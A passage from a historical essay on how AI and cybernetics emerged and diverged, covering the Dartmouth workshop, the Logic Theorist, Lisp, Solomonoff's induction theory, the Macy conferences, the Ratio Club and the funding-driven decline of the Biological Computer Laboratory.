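| January 1956 | Simon tells his students that he and Newell have "invented a thinking machine" | The organisers are still choosing participants |
| May 1956 | Newell and Simon call the program "completely specified" | McCarthy sends Morison eleven names |
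| June 1956 | RAND report with the full program, dated 15 June | Opens about 18 June |
| August 1956 | First proof by a computer | Closes on 17 August |

The program works backwards from the theorem it has to prove. It first tries substitution, replacing the variables in an axiom or an earlier theorem to see whether the result matches. For example, one axiom is that "*p* or *p*" implies *p*. Replacing *p* with not-*p* gives "not-*p* or not-*p*" implies not-*p*. *Principia* defines "*p* implies *q*" as "not-*p* or *q*", so "not-*p* or not-*p*" means "*p* implies not-*p*". The program has proved that if *p* implies not-*p*, then not-*p*. When substitution fails, it looks for an earlier theorem that would yield the goal if some other statement were true, then tries to prove that statement.

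The Logic Theorist, running on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. For a later theorem, it found a shorter proof than the one in the book, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him.

Newell and Simon's program was not yet running on a machine when they arrived at Dartmouth, according to the historical section of Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (2026), although the paper opens with the common story that they brought a working program. In early 1956 Simon's wife, children and graduate students had acted out its parts by hand. Moews has now run that first version on a computer, apparently for the first time. He had to repair one routine that never stopped because it kept replacing a variable with an expression containing the same variable. He also added instructions for printing proofs,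 since the program could detect that it had found a proof but not print it. The repaired program proves 40 of the 52 theorems. The repairs make that figure approximate, but the method clearly worked before the workshop.

### From Minsky's diagrams to Gelernter's prover

Newell, Simon and Shaw had given up geometry in 1955 to avoid simulating diagrams and visual perception. Minsky thought diagrams would make the work easier, and at Dartmouth he proposed a machine that would draw a figure and use it to decide what to try to prove. If the machine needed a pair of equal angles, for example, it could immediately drop any pair that was plainly unequal in an accurate drawing. This would shorten the search, although the drawing could not serve as a proof.

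According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, on 7 August Rochester liked Minsky's ideas but did not think they were concrete enough to start on. He must have changed his mind quickly, because he described the ideas to Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD who had not been at the workshop, and Gelernter started work in September. By 1959 Gelernter had a program that proved geometry theorems, and in 1987 McCarthy still considered it IBM's best work in AI.

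This is the clearest case of a result the summer produced. One participant passed an idea to another, and within weeks a third person was working on it. Minsky and Rochester had been planning the workshop together since 1955, so they might well have discussed geometry anyway, but probably not at such length.

### From list processing to Lisp

The Logic Theorist had to handle expressions that grew and shrank unpredictably, so Newell, Shaw and Simon invented a series of languages, called IPL, for working with lists. The computer stores each item on a list with the address of the next one, so a program can insert an item by changing an address or two, without moving the others.

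McCarthy took this idea from Newell, Simon and Shaw. As a consultant to Gelernter's project, he suggested a list-processing language based on Fortran, IBM's new language for writing formulas. Gelernter's group built one and, in an addition McCarthy thought essential, made *cons* a function, so that programmers could use its result inside a larger expression. *Cons* puts an item at the front of a list, so cons(A, cons(B, empty)) builds the list (A, B) in a single expression.

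McCarthy then found a way to define functions in terms of themselves. The length of a list, for instance, is 0 if the list is empty and otherwise 1 plus the length of the rest. Fortran did not allow a function to call itself, and in the fall of 1958 McCarthy started a new language, Lisp, which AI researchers used for decades. Shrager, who spent months writing an IPL interpreter, reports that IPL already had nearly everything in Lisp. The exceptions were Lisp's single notation for programs and data and its automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer uses.

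Lisp therefore drew heavily on IPL, but the Dartmouth workshop mattered less to it. McCarthy had talked to Newell and Simon in Pittsburgh before the workshop, and Newell and Shaw published a description of their language in 1957, so he would almost certainly have learned about list processing without the workshop. The same can't be said of the detour through IBM, because it depended on Gelernter's project.

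### Solomonoff's theory of induction

Ray Solomonoff had been looking for a general method of discovery since 1942, when he was about 16. He learned about Turing machines from Minsky and McCarthy several years before the workshop. At Dartmouth, McCarthy suggested that he imagine a computer printing the sequence he wanted to predict. Solomonoff wrote about the suggestion in his notes for 23 July 1956, so the evidence for this influence, unlike the evidence for most others claimed for the summer, does not depend on later memories.

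The suggestion helped with a problem that had bothered him since he read Shannon. He thought the probability of data should depend on how few bits it takes to store the data. But anyone can store any data in a single bit by inventing a code in which "1" stands for all of it. The trick fails if the data must come from a program for one fixed computer, because the program then has to contain whatever the computer needs to produce it.

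Solomonoff arrived at his theory, which he called algorithmic probability, in 1960. It predicts what comes next using every program that reproduces the data so far, and a program's weight in the prediction halves with each extra bit of length. Suppose only three programs fit. One is 3 bits long and predicts that the next symbol is 0, so its weight is 1/8. The other two are 5 bits long and predict a 1, so their weights are 1/32 each, or 1/16 together. Under the theory, 0 is then twice as likely as 1.

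Ray Solomonoff's report was as important as he had thought. Calvin Mooers, who worked on information retrieval, came across it at a symposium at MIT that September. According to Grace Solomonoff, Mooers invited Ray to work with him and won a government contract for what he called "a program of purely speculative thinking". Ray had already worked on induction for fourteen years and would have continued without the workshop. But the workshop gave him a useful idea and a reason to write his own ideas down, and the report brought him funding.

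### Why Minsky turned to symbols

Minsky worked on neural networks in the early 1950s and on symbolic AI after Dartmouth. Historians usually associate the field's turn to symbols with Newell and Simon, whose program was the best example of what symbols could do, but Minsky attributed his own change to Ray Solomonoff's scheme for induction. In a 2010 collection of tributes to Solomonoff, he wrote that the scheme "completely replaced my older approach", and he repeated this in a conversation the following year.

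Tributes to lifelong friends tend to be generous, and the dates also cast doubt on this one. A paper that Minsky wrote in early July 1956 already describes a machine for proving theorems in logic, and Ray didn't give his first talk on induction until 10 July. Ray could have influenced Minsky earlier, since they had been friends since 1952 and often talked in Cambridge, but then the workshop deserves less of the credit.

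Minsky also told the historian Pamela McCorduck that the Logic Theorist had not surprised him because he had sketched a search procedure for his geometry machine and simulated it by hand "in an hour or so". By his account, he had reached a similar method on his own.

Ray may well have persuaded Minsky to use symbols. But Ray's machine generalised from examples using probability, while Minsky's used rules of thumb to search for proofs, which is much closer to what Newell and Simon were doing. Even in 2011, Minsky said he was not sure Ray's later theory was "a good line to pursue". Grace Solomonoff accepts that Newell and Simon did by far the most to spread symbolic methods in the field as a whole.

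### The name and the other meetings

McCarthy thought the workshop's main contribution was to name the subject. In the spring of 1958, he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence project. McCarthy recalled that Wiesner received them "enthusiastically rather than with a blank stare". The name may have helped, but so may the quality of the two applicants, and McCarthy was not a neutral judge of a name he had chosen. It was also in the 1955 proposal, before the workshop, so the meeting only helped to spread it.

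Researchers had other places to meet. At a computer conference in Los Angeles in March 1955, a session on learning machines included Newell on chess and Selfridge on recognising patterns. The MIT symposium where Mooers found Ray's report was on information theory and took place in September 1956, less than four weeks after Dartmouth closed. Its proceedings included Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist and a paper by Rochester and colleagues on simulating Hebb's theory of the brain. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller also spoke, and Miller later dated the birth of cognitive science to the symposium's second day. AI and cognitive science therefore trace their origins to meetings in the same summer, and the Logic Theorist featured at both.

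Someone would very likely have pursued AI even if the Rockefeller Foundation had turned McCarthy down. Newell and Simon would still have had their program and an audience at MIT, and Samuel would have kept working on checkers. Gelernter's prover might not have existed, Lisp would have developed differently, and the field might have kept Newell and Simon's name for it, "complex information processing".

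### What the Macy members took home

The Macy members returned to their own disciplines, and Whitaker observes that none claimed to have become a "cybernetician". They mainly wanted to see how the new ideas could help their research, and they had little practical reason to change fields. Most were established in their professions, and the Macy Foundation paid for a few days of conversation a year, whereas McCarthy and Minsky wanted a laboratory.

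The results are therefore scattered through other fields, and Bateson's work is the best place to look for them. In the 1930s, after fieldwork in New Guinea, he described how two groups can provoke each other into increasingly extreme behaviour, but he could not explain well what keeps this process from tearing a society apart. He later used negative feedback to explain it, in a new edition of his book *Naven* published in 1958.

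Bateson also took these ideas into psychiatry. In 1956 he and three colleagues in California proposed that schizophrenia could develop in a child who repeatedly receives contradictory messages and can neither point out the contradiction nor escape it. They called this situation a double bind. For instance, a mother might tell her son to come closer, then stiffen when he does. Later research did not support the double bind as a cause of schizophrenia, but the idea encouraged therapists to treat the family as a system in which each person's behaviour sustains everyone else's.

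Whitaker thinks that Bateson, Mead and Frank might have brought feedback into the social sciences even if the 1942 meeting had been the only one, although more slowly. That is plausible, but the double bind is less likely to have come from that meeting alone, because it is a theory about messages and the group took up communication theory only in the later 1940s.

Mead helped spread the ideas by working on the published proceedings. Holland and Husbands (2011), in *The origins of British cybernetics*, attribute the wide influence of the later Macy conferences to these transcripts. The transcripts are also the only result that certainly would not exist without the meetings. In *The Cybernetics Group*, Heims argues that the conferences played a significant part in the development of the American sciences after the war. But he found much of the social science unconvincing, and he thought some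 of it had "only a thin scientific veneer". The conferences could have changed the topics social scientists discussed without improving their knowledge.

The conferences' influence on cognitive science is harder to determine because the field drew on McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron and Shannon's theory of information, both of which originated elsewhere.

### A large meeting in Paris

In January 1951, between 250 and 300 people met in Paris for six days to discuss calculating machines and human thought. Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and the British neurophysiologist Grey Walter attended, along with many of Europe's leading computer builders. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the meeting, as it later did Dartmouth. Carpenter (2018), in *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, counts 38 presentations and asks why so little came of them.

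Carpenter's main answer is that hardly anyone recognised the importance of the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory along with its data and can therefore run any program. Turing had published his paper on machine intelligence a few months earlier, but he did not attend, and no speaker discussed the paper. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge described what his group had already done with a stored-program computer, and the proceedings record no discussion of his talk. Carpenter also suspects that language was a barrier and thinks the meeting had too many aims.

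IEEE Spectrum's *Cybernetics, Computer Design, and a Meeting of the Minds* describes how the organiser, Louis Couffignal, planned a computer with many calculating units and as little memory as possible, almost the opposite of the design that succeeded. According to Carpenter, Couffignal asked a French engineer who was already working on a stored-program computer to talk only about analog machines. The company building Couffignal's computer went bankrupt in 1952, and his laboratory eventually bought a conventional one from Britain.

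The Paris meeting succeeded in part. It helped establish numerical analysis, the study of methods for calculating with numbers, in French universities, and it was the first gathering of what became the country's computing community. But few people outside France remember it. Herbert (2022), writing to a mailing list for historians of computing, calls the French proceedings "almost unknown", although they run to some 570 pages. He also points to a 2017 article on whether Paris was the birthplace of artificial intelligence.

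### A small club in London

John Bates, a neurologist, started the Ratio Club in 1949 so that people interested in cybernetics could talk freely after a meal and some beer. Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* lists 21 members, including Turing, Ashby and MacKay, and 38 known meetings, most of them in the basement of a London hospital. Bates wanted people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". He excluded professors because younger scientists might not argue openly in front of them.

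The club probably changed the work of Horace Barlow, then a doctoral student in physiology. Shannon's papers were hard to find in Britain, and Bates sent Barlow copies with the invitation. Barlow learned more about information theory at the meetings, especially from the mathematician Philip Woodward. He went on to argue that the nervous system recodes sensory signals to remove redundancy. When someone looks at a blank wall, for example, neighbouring receptors in the eye send much the same signal, and the brain could do less processing by responding mainly to the edges. He later argued instead that the brain uses redundancy, but information theory shaped his research throughout.

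Members also corrected one another. In 1950 Ashby tried to work out how much information an animal's genes must contain to specify its body. Thomas Gold, later a famous astronomer, answered that one bit can set off a very complicated process if the machinery for it already exists. Ashby recorded the exchange in his journal.

Other evidence for the club's influence is weaker than it looks. Its members wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of what is now the leading journal of information theory. But the papers came from a London symposium in September 1950, only a year after the club began, and Bates had deliberately chosen members who were already doing this kind of work. The figure therefore mainly reflects his choice of members.

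The Ratio Club never tried to found a field, and its members resisted a proposal to turn it into a formal society with a more open membership. The anatomist Donald Sholl told Bates that the club was among the most important influences on his work because nobody there had to be on guard. Regular meetings ended in 1955, as careers and families took up more time and cybernetics became respectable. Nine members came to a last reunion in November 1958, after a symposium on mechanised thought that one of them, Albert Uttley, had organised near London. McCarthy, Minsky and Selfridge all published papers in the symposium's proceedings, so a club member gave the Dartmouth group one of its early chances to publish.

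### Survivorship bias

Studying only the meetings that founded fields can lead to survivorship bias, because it leaves out the meetings that didn't. Suppose 100 meetings take place on new subjects. Eighty mix disciplines and twenty don't, and a new field follows one in twenty of each kind. That makes four founding meetings that mixed disciplines and one that didn't. A historian who looks only at these five might conclude that mixing disciplines helps to found fields, when in this example it makes no difference.

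The Macy Foundation held about 150 other conferences, many with the same purpose as the ten on cybernetics, but none is famous as the birth of a field. Some may have been valuable to medicine in ways that historians of computing would not notice. Even so, getting experts from different disciplines to talk informally was not enough to found a field.

Paris also makes Dartmouth harder to explain. Carpenter blames mixed aims and the absence of important people for the failure in Paris, but Dartmouth had the same faults. Its participants could not agree on a project, and most of them stayed only briefly. If AI had come to nothing, historians could have used these facts to explain why. The meetings did differ, since several people at Dartmouth understood what programmable computers could do, and some soon had laboratories where they could work on them. But these differences are easy to pick out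 now because we know which meeting became famous. A fairer test would start with a list of meetings drawn up before their results were known.

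## How cybernetics broke up and AI narrowed

At the American Society for Cybernetics' first conference, in 1967, Margaret Mead looked back on the Macy conferences. She said the members had wanted a language in which people from different disciplines could do research together, but "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby (2008) quotes her in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* and adds that perhaps it never came together. By contrast, AI had three leading laboratories, a generous funder in Washington and a favoured method by the late 1960s, and its leaders had dropped much of what people discussed at Dartmouth.

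### Wiener's break with McCulloch

In the winter of 1951–52, Wiener cut off all contact with McCulloch, Pitts and their colleague Jerome Lettvin. McCulloch was about to leave Chicago for MIT, where the group had expected to work alongside Wiener.

*Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's 2005 biography of Wiener, traces the quarrel to his wife, Margaret, who told him that young men in McCulloch's circle had seduced their daughter. The book concludes that the story was false. It relies heavily on interviews recorded decades later, so the evidence for Wiener's motive is weaker than the evidence for the break. The break hurt Pitts most, because he had been devoted to Wiener. He gradually gave up research and destroyed his unfinished doctoral thesis.

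Even so, the quarrel explains little of the break-up of cybernetics. Wiener and von Neumann had stopped attending the Macy conferences months before the quarrel, and McCulloch's group kept producing good work after it. In 1959 he, Pitts, Lettvin and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana published a celebrated study of the frog's eye. Umpleby, in *Revisiting Warren S. McCulloch*, explains that the eye does not send the brain a picture. Some cells in the retina respond to a passing shadow and others to a small, dark, moving speck, so the signal already indicates roughly what the frog should do.

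The quarrel probably harmed cybernetics at MIT more than it harmed the Macy group. University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"* names MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics as one of the two main American centres of cybernetics after the conferences. For twelve years, until Wiener died in 1964, the field's two best-known figures worked at the same university without collaborating. MIT was the most likely place for a cybernetics department, and the quarrel greatly reduced the chance of one.

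### Shannon's warning and the separate professions

Shannon had scientific reasons for keeping his distance. In "The Bandwagon", a one-page editorial of March 1956, he wrote that information theory had become "something of a scientific bandwagon". He thought its ideas might well be useful in psychology, economics and other fields. But he considered the core of the subject a branch of mathematics, and applying it to people required the slow work of forming and testing hypotheses, not just borrowing words like "entropy". He feared that interest in the field would collapse once people noticed that the words did not solve their problems, and he asked his colleagues to publish only their best research.

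McCulloch had asked the Macy members for similar restraint in 1953, but information theorists could follow the advice more easily. They had theorems to prove, telephone companies that wanted the results and, since 1951, a professional group within the Institute of Radio Engineers. Cyberneticians could not stop carrying ideas between disciplines without giving up cybernetics. The separation was under way before Shannon wrote his editorial, so the editorial is more a sign of it than a cause.

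Umpleby's history divides the original cyberneticians into roughly four lines of research.

| Founders | What their work became | Main organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, von Neumann | Computer science, AI and robotics | Association for Computing Machinery; American Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| Wiener | Control and systems engineering | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |
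| McCulloch | Second-order cybernetics | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Bateson, Mead | Work in anthropology, psychology and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics; a group within the International Sociological Association |

The table simplifies the history. Turing never attended a Macy conference. Engineers had analysed feedback long before Wiener wrote about it, so control engineering took less from him than the table suggests. Control engineers founded their own international federation in 1957. The table also omits information theory and cognitive science, which took up many of the Macy group's questions about messages and minds.

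### Three laboratories and one patron

Umpleby dates the separation of AI from cybernetics to Dartmouth, where people who wanted to understand the brain parted from people who wanted useful machines. According to *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher* (2018), the separation became entrenched only over the following decade, as AI researchers settled in computer science departments and cyberneticians in electrical engineering.

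The historian Thomas Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM how a few Dartmouth participants built the institutions of AI. McCarthy and Minsky started a group at MIT in 1958, and by 1962 McCarthy had moved to Stanford, where he started another. Newell and Simon built the third at what became Carnegie Mellon University. Both Stanford and Carnegie set up computer science departments in 1965. All four men were among the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. Most people who entered AI from then on had graduate training in computer science, so the field's next teachers came from these laboratories.

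The money came largely from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Department of Defense created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. According to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider became the first head of its computing office in October 1962 and paid for whole research centres. Techopedia reports that MIT received one grant of $2.2 million in 1963. The grant supported Project MAC, which included Minsky's group but also much other computing work.

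ARPA's computing office and the laboratories it funded were unusually close. Licklider came from MIT, returned there to run Project MAC, and later headed the ARPA office a second time. Kitchen Closet's *The Man Who Buried His Teacher* quotes Haigh calling this "a little too cozy by modern standards". Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* reports that the head of the office customarily chose his own successor until the mid-1970s. Outsiders would have found it hard to get in. But Licklider was not hostile to cybernetics, since he had been a guest at the 1950 Macy conference. He wanted people and computers to work together, and the AI groups had the computers and programmers to attempt it.

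### From neural networks to symbols

Neural networks were still a respectable part of AI around 1960. The best known was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell with Navy funding. It had a threshold, like McCulloch and Pitts's idealised neuron, but each input had its own weight, and the machine adjusted the weights when it made a mistake. This let it learn to classify patterns from examples.

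In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of such machines. One limit is easy to prove. If a single unit has two inputs, no choice of weights will make it fire when exactly one of them is on and not otherwise. It must not fire when both are off, so its threshold has to be above zero. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight has to be at least as large as the threshold. But then the two weights add up to at least twice the threshold, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

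Adding a second layer solves the problem. One neuron fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and a third fires only if the first does and the second does not. McCulloch and Pitts showed in 1943 how to wire such networks by hand. But in 1969 researchers still had no good general method for training a network's inner connections from examples, and they did not widely adopt one until the 1980s.

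*A brief history of AI* (2021) says the book contributed to worldwide cuts in funding for neural networks, even though it was not a general critique of them. The book probably hurt neural network research, but it came late. A citation analysis described by Haigh found that work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and much less cited in the 1970s and 1980s. ARPA was already funding the symbolic laboratories years before 1969. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Marvin Denicoff, who ran information sciences at the Office of Naval Research, recalled a large gap between what the Navy gave Rosenblatt and what ARPA gave symbolic AI. Umpleby offers a simpler reason, that nobody yet knew how to make large networks organise themselves, while anyone with a computer could write a program.

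At the second international AI conference, in London in 1971, the organisers made the division formal by deciding to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition. Researchers on vision and neural networks founded their own conferences. By the 1970s symbolic researchers had what *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) calls "almost undisputed control" of research money, graduate programmes and journals, so students had few places to study neural networks.

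The choice was reasonable given the machines of the time, but it was wrong about what would eventually work. Small groups around David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton revived neural networks in the 1980s, and the leading AI systems now rely on them.

### Small domains and expert systems

AI researchers also narrowed the problems they worked on. Newell and Simon followed the Logic Theorist with the General Problem Solver, which was meant to apply one method to many kinds of problem. It worked on puzzles, but its results elsewhere were disappointing. By around 1970 researchers were getting better results in small, closed domains. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, at MIT, could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks in fairly natural English because it had a complete description of the table and covered no other subject.

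Expert systems turned this restriction into an advantage. Their designers interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as rules. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise on infections, contained several hundred. Under one of them, if a bacterium was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and did not hold a standard laboratory stain, that was evidence that it belonged to a particular group. The program chained such rules together to reach a diagnosis. It needed far less search than a general problem solver, but its rules could not be used for other medical problems, such as a broken leg.

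Haigh observes that a few demonstration programs stayed in textbooks as proofs of concept although their techniques worked only in very specific situations. Ray Solomonoff had pointed out the risk of such narrowness in 1956. Some of the specialised systems were useful, however.

### The Biological Computer Laboratory

Heinz von Foerster tried to give cybernetics a laboratory of its own. After the Macy conferences ended, he spent a sabbatical learning neurophysiology from McCulloch and Rosenblueth. On 1 January 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Ashby moved there from England in 1961. Müller (2000), in *A Brief History of the BCL*, counts just over a hundred authors among its staff, students and guests, who wrote on subjects from blood cells to dance.

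Its early machines followed the Macy group's interest in networks of simple units. Paul Weston, a graduate student, built the numa-rete, an array of photocells that counted the objects placed on it, whatever their shapes. Its units all worked at the same time, whereas an ordinary computer of the period carried out one instruction at a time. Murray Babcock's "artificial ear" used banks of filters to pick out many frequencies at once. According to *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, both machines were among the earliest parallel computers.

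The laboratory did almost no teaching in its first ten years. It paid students to work on projects but offered no course of study. It also depended heavily on von Foerster, who understood all the groups, though they did not all understand one another. Maturana, who worked there as a guest, could not recall anything one would call a BCL meeting, whereas the Macy conferences had at least put everyone in the same room.

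Outside sponsors paid nearly all the costs. Müller lists 25 grants, which can be sorted by the year they began. Renewals count separately.

| Grant began | Military sponsor | Other sponsor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1960 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1961–1964 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 1965–1969 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 1970–1974 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Eleven of the 25 came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. This suited von Foerster as long as the officials there liked his work, because he needed little from his university. But it also left him with few supporters on campus when the money stopped.

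### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, Congress limited military research spending through the Mansfield Amendment, which required each project to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", as quoted on The Portal Wiki. Umpleby describes the amendment as an attempt to calm campuses where students were protesting against military research. It put basic research at risk, including work unrelated to weapons.

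Von Foerster told the Pentagon frankly that his research on cognition had no military use, which made it ineligible for funding. At about the same time, the Air Force dissolved the directorate that had supported him and removed its two leading officials, Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a researcher in Georgia with a contract from the same office, had just heard that he would get more money when he learned by telegram, on 6 January 1970, that there had been none since December.

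Müller, in *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, follows the decline through von Foerster's letters. In July 1970 von Foerster was travelling to Washington almost every second week to look for a new sponsor, and he described the place as "a madhouse full of paranoiacs". The Air Force gave him one more grant, which ran until September 1972, but the first-year budget in his proposals fell from $69,875 in 1970 to $50,000 in 1971. By August 1972 he had one employee and was paying the other expenses himself.

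His best hope was the National Science Foundation. In February 1972 he asked it for $917,841 over four years to build a system that would let ordinary citizens ask a computer questions about social problems in plain English. The foundation refused. The laboratory's last project was a student anthology, for which he asked a small California foundation for $16,000. He arranged to retire in 1974, and the laboratory had closed completely by 1976. About ten years later, an interviewer found that nobody at the university remembered it.

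The amendment also affected AI. Congress later softened and repealed it, but Telepolis reports that ARPA still moved from basic research towards applications. *A brief history of AI* says the agency now wanted timetables and deliverables, and presents the cuts as the start of an "AI winter" that lasted until the 1980s. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, disputes this, arguing that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Haigh reports in lecture slides that membership of the ACM's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

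Both accounts can be partly right, because the cuts fell mainly on the few laboratories that had received the most money. AI could survive the cuts because many computer science departments were teaching it by then, and their professors kept their salaries when a grant ended. ARPA also still wanted some AI research. In 1971 it began a five-year programme on understanding speech, which had a military use that was easy to explain.

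### Whether AI researchers cut off the money

Some writers blame the end of cybernetics on its rivals. The biologist Peter Cariani wrote in 2010 that the supporters of symbolic AI "ruthlessly defunded" cybernetics in the mid-1960s, when he says they gained control of national funding sources (quoted in Rodemann and Bailie, 2025, *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*).

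The BCL's grant record does not fit that date. Twelve of its 25 grants began between 1965 and 1969, more than in any other period. This count doesn't show how much money the grants provided, but a laboratory whose enemies controlled its funding would hardly have received so many. In addition, its main sponsor was an Air Force office, not ARPA, where the AI laboratories had their influence.

Some archival evidence shows hostility. Von Foerster kept anonymous reviews of his late proposals, and Müller quotes four. A specialist in perception doubted that the proposed machines could handle human thought. An apparent computer expert wanted a different programming language, and a third reviewer, probably a social scientist, questioned whether the project would be useful to society. The fourth found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". This reviewer knew the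 work of Winograd and Papert in some detail, so Müller infers a connection with MIT.

That is one hostile review, probably by someone close to a rival laboratory. It may have helped get the proposal rejected, but three people from other fields also had doubts, and the plan was very ambitious for 1972. The letters Müller publishes blame the reorganisation in Washington, the Nixon years and the university's growing resemblance to a corporation, and don't mention AI researchers. Von Foerster might not have known who was advising his sponsors, so the letters don't rule out a campaign against him, but there is no direct evidence that anyone organised one.

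The accusation is stronger for neural networks. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert told the story as a fairy tale in which two sister sciences compete for the riches of "Lord DARPA" (the agency's later name), and the artificial sister sends Minsky and Papert to kill the natural one with their book *Perceptrons*. He also admitted there that some hostility had been behind the book, and that he and Minsky had thought people were wasting money on neural networks. So they did want to influence where the money went, but they did it by publishing proofs that anyone could check, which is a legitimate way to argue about research.

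A milder version of Cariani's claim is easier to support. ARPA's money made symbolic AI attractive to students and universities, and approaches without similar funding shrank by comparison. This would have happened even without hostile reviews from AI researchers.

### Second-order cybernetics

While his laboratory was failing, von Foerster was changing what he meant by cybernetics. At a 1974 meeting in Philadelphia he introduced the term "second-order cybernetics", in which researchers study their own part in the system as well as the system itself. Earlier researchers had studied systems from outside, as an engineer studies a thermostat. A second-order researcher would also ask who chose 20 degrees as the goal, and why the engineer drew the system's boundary around the heater and the room but left out the people who pay for the fuel.

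HistPhil (2026) connects the idea with his work for the Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropological research. He saw there that funding anthropologists could change the culture or language they had gone to study, so donors who want to understand a grant's effects have to count themselves as part of the system. This is useful for social research, but it is less clear what an engineer or a physiologist should do differently, and some of the later writing was closer to philosophy than to anything they would recognise as science.

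Von Foerster found new readers in California, among family therapists who had already learned from Bateson, and in Germany, where the sociologist Niklas Luhmann used several of von Foerster's ideas in his theory of society. The American Society for Cybernetics did less well. It usually had fewer than 400 members and lost control of its journal in a dispute with the publisher. In 1987 its members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, and membership fell to about a hundred. The narrower agenda may have made the society more coherent, but it also drove out members who had joined for other reasons.

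Kline ends the history of American cybernetics in 1975. Umpleby objects that cybernetics societies and journals continued to grow, mainly in Europe, and he is right that people went on working under that name. But he also says that the United States had no university programmes in cybernetics and no government money for it, which nearly concedes Kline's point. Since 2020 the American Society for Cybernetics has supported a revival called #NewMacy. According to Pangaro and Temizel, its first five meetings were on pandemics, the harms of AI and resilience.

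### Disciplines, quarrels, departments and money

Cybernetics drew on many disciplines, and Umpleby thinks this kept its researchers from agreeing on fundamentals. He cites Eric Dent's doctoral research, which identified eight ways the new systems sciences departed from older science, such as their treatment of causality and of the observer. Each branch emphasised a different combination, so a question that was central to one hardly arose in another. The argument is plausible, but mixed origins can't be enough to break up a field. The early professors of computer science also came from mathematics, electrical engineering and elsewhere, and they assembled a curriculum from what each of them knew. This gave their students a common training that the professors had lacked.

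Personal conflict is the weakest explanation for the breakup of cybernetics. AI had its own feuds, including the one over perceptrons, and grew anyway. Wiener's quarrel mattered mainly because cybernetics had so few institutions that losing one partnership could do lasting damage.

The lack of departments and students explains more. Umpleby reports that the few American programmes in cybernetics usually closed when their founders retired or died, and the BCL followed that pattern. Von Foerster had twelve graduate students in 1974, so the laboratory trained people, but no department of cybernetics existed to hire them. Umpleby, a graduate of the laboratory, made his career in a department of management. New AI graduates, by contrast, could apply for posts in a growing number of computer science departments and train more students there.

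Müller overstates the role of money, even by his own evidence, when he attributes the decline of the BCL to "a lack of funding only". Money explains why the laboratory failed when it did, but not why nobody at Illinois found a successor for von Foerster, or why his department head, according to a letter by von Foerster's wife, Mai, sighed with relief on hearing that he was leaving. By then von Foerster had faced a hearing over obscenity and drugs because of a student publication from one of his courses, and his work had moved far from electrical engineering.

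The causes also depended on one another. A subject that spans a dozen disciplines is hard to turn into a degree, and without a degree it has no department to support it when a sponsor withdraws. AI's advantage came partly from ARPA, whose money helped build the departments, and partly from the computer. Universities needed people who could teach programming whether or not they cared about thinking machines, and cybernetics offered nothing in such wide demand.

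### Whether dispersal was a success

Perhaps cybernetics disappeared because its ideas had become ordinary and no longer needed a field of their own. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Cyber-Renaissance* credits it with giving rise to control theory, cognitive science, artificial intelligence and the study of how people use computers, among other fields. *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world* similarly reports that by 1970 money was going to newer fields that put cybernetic ideas to more immediate use.

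The reply is a good one if the aim was Fremont-Smith's. He wanted scientists to understand one another's work and never asked the Macy members to found a discipline. Bateson's use of feedback in family therapy and Barlow's use of information theory in physiology would count as successes by that standard, though not by Mead's standard of joint research.

The list of fields descended from cybernetics is also too long. Control theory and information theory had roots of their own, and AI's founders deliberately kept their distance from Wiener. If a field had absorbed cybernetics, we would expect its researchers to use the earlier work. But Umpleby complains that complex-systems researchers at the Santa Fe Institute rarely refer to cybernetics and have reinvented some of its main ideas.

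A recent example comes from machine learning, where a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. A traffic app that predicts a clear road may send so many drivers there that the road fills up. A low credit score may lead lenders to charge more, and the higher payments may then cause the default that the score predicted. Rodemann and Bailie describe the growing study of such loops as a revival of Wiener's ideas almost eight decades after his book. The Macy group had discussed similar loops in markets and arms races, but it had no department or steady supply of students, so few people were left to develop the mathematics. Researchers can recover an idea like this from old books, but they may take decades to notice that they need it.

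## What studies of conferences and mixed teams have measured

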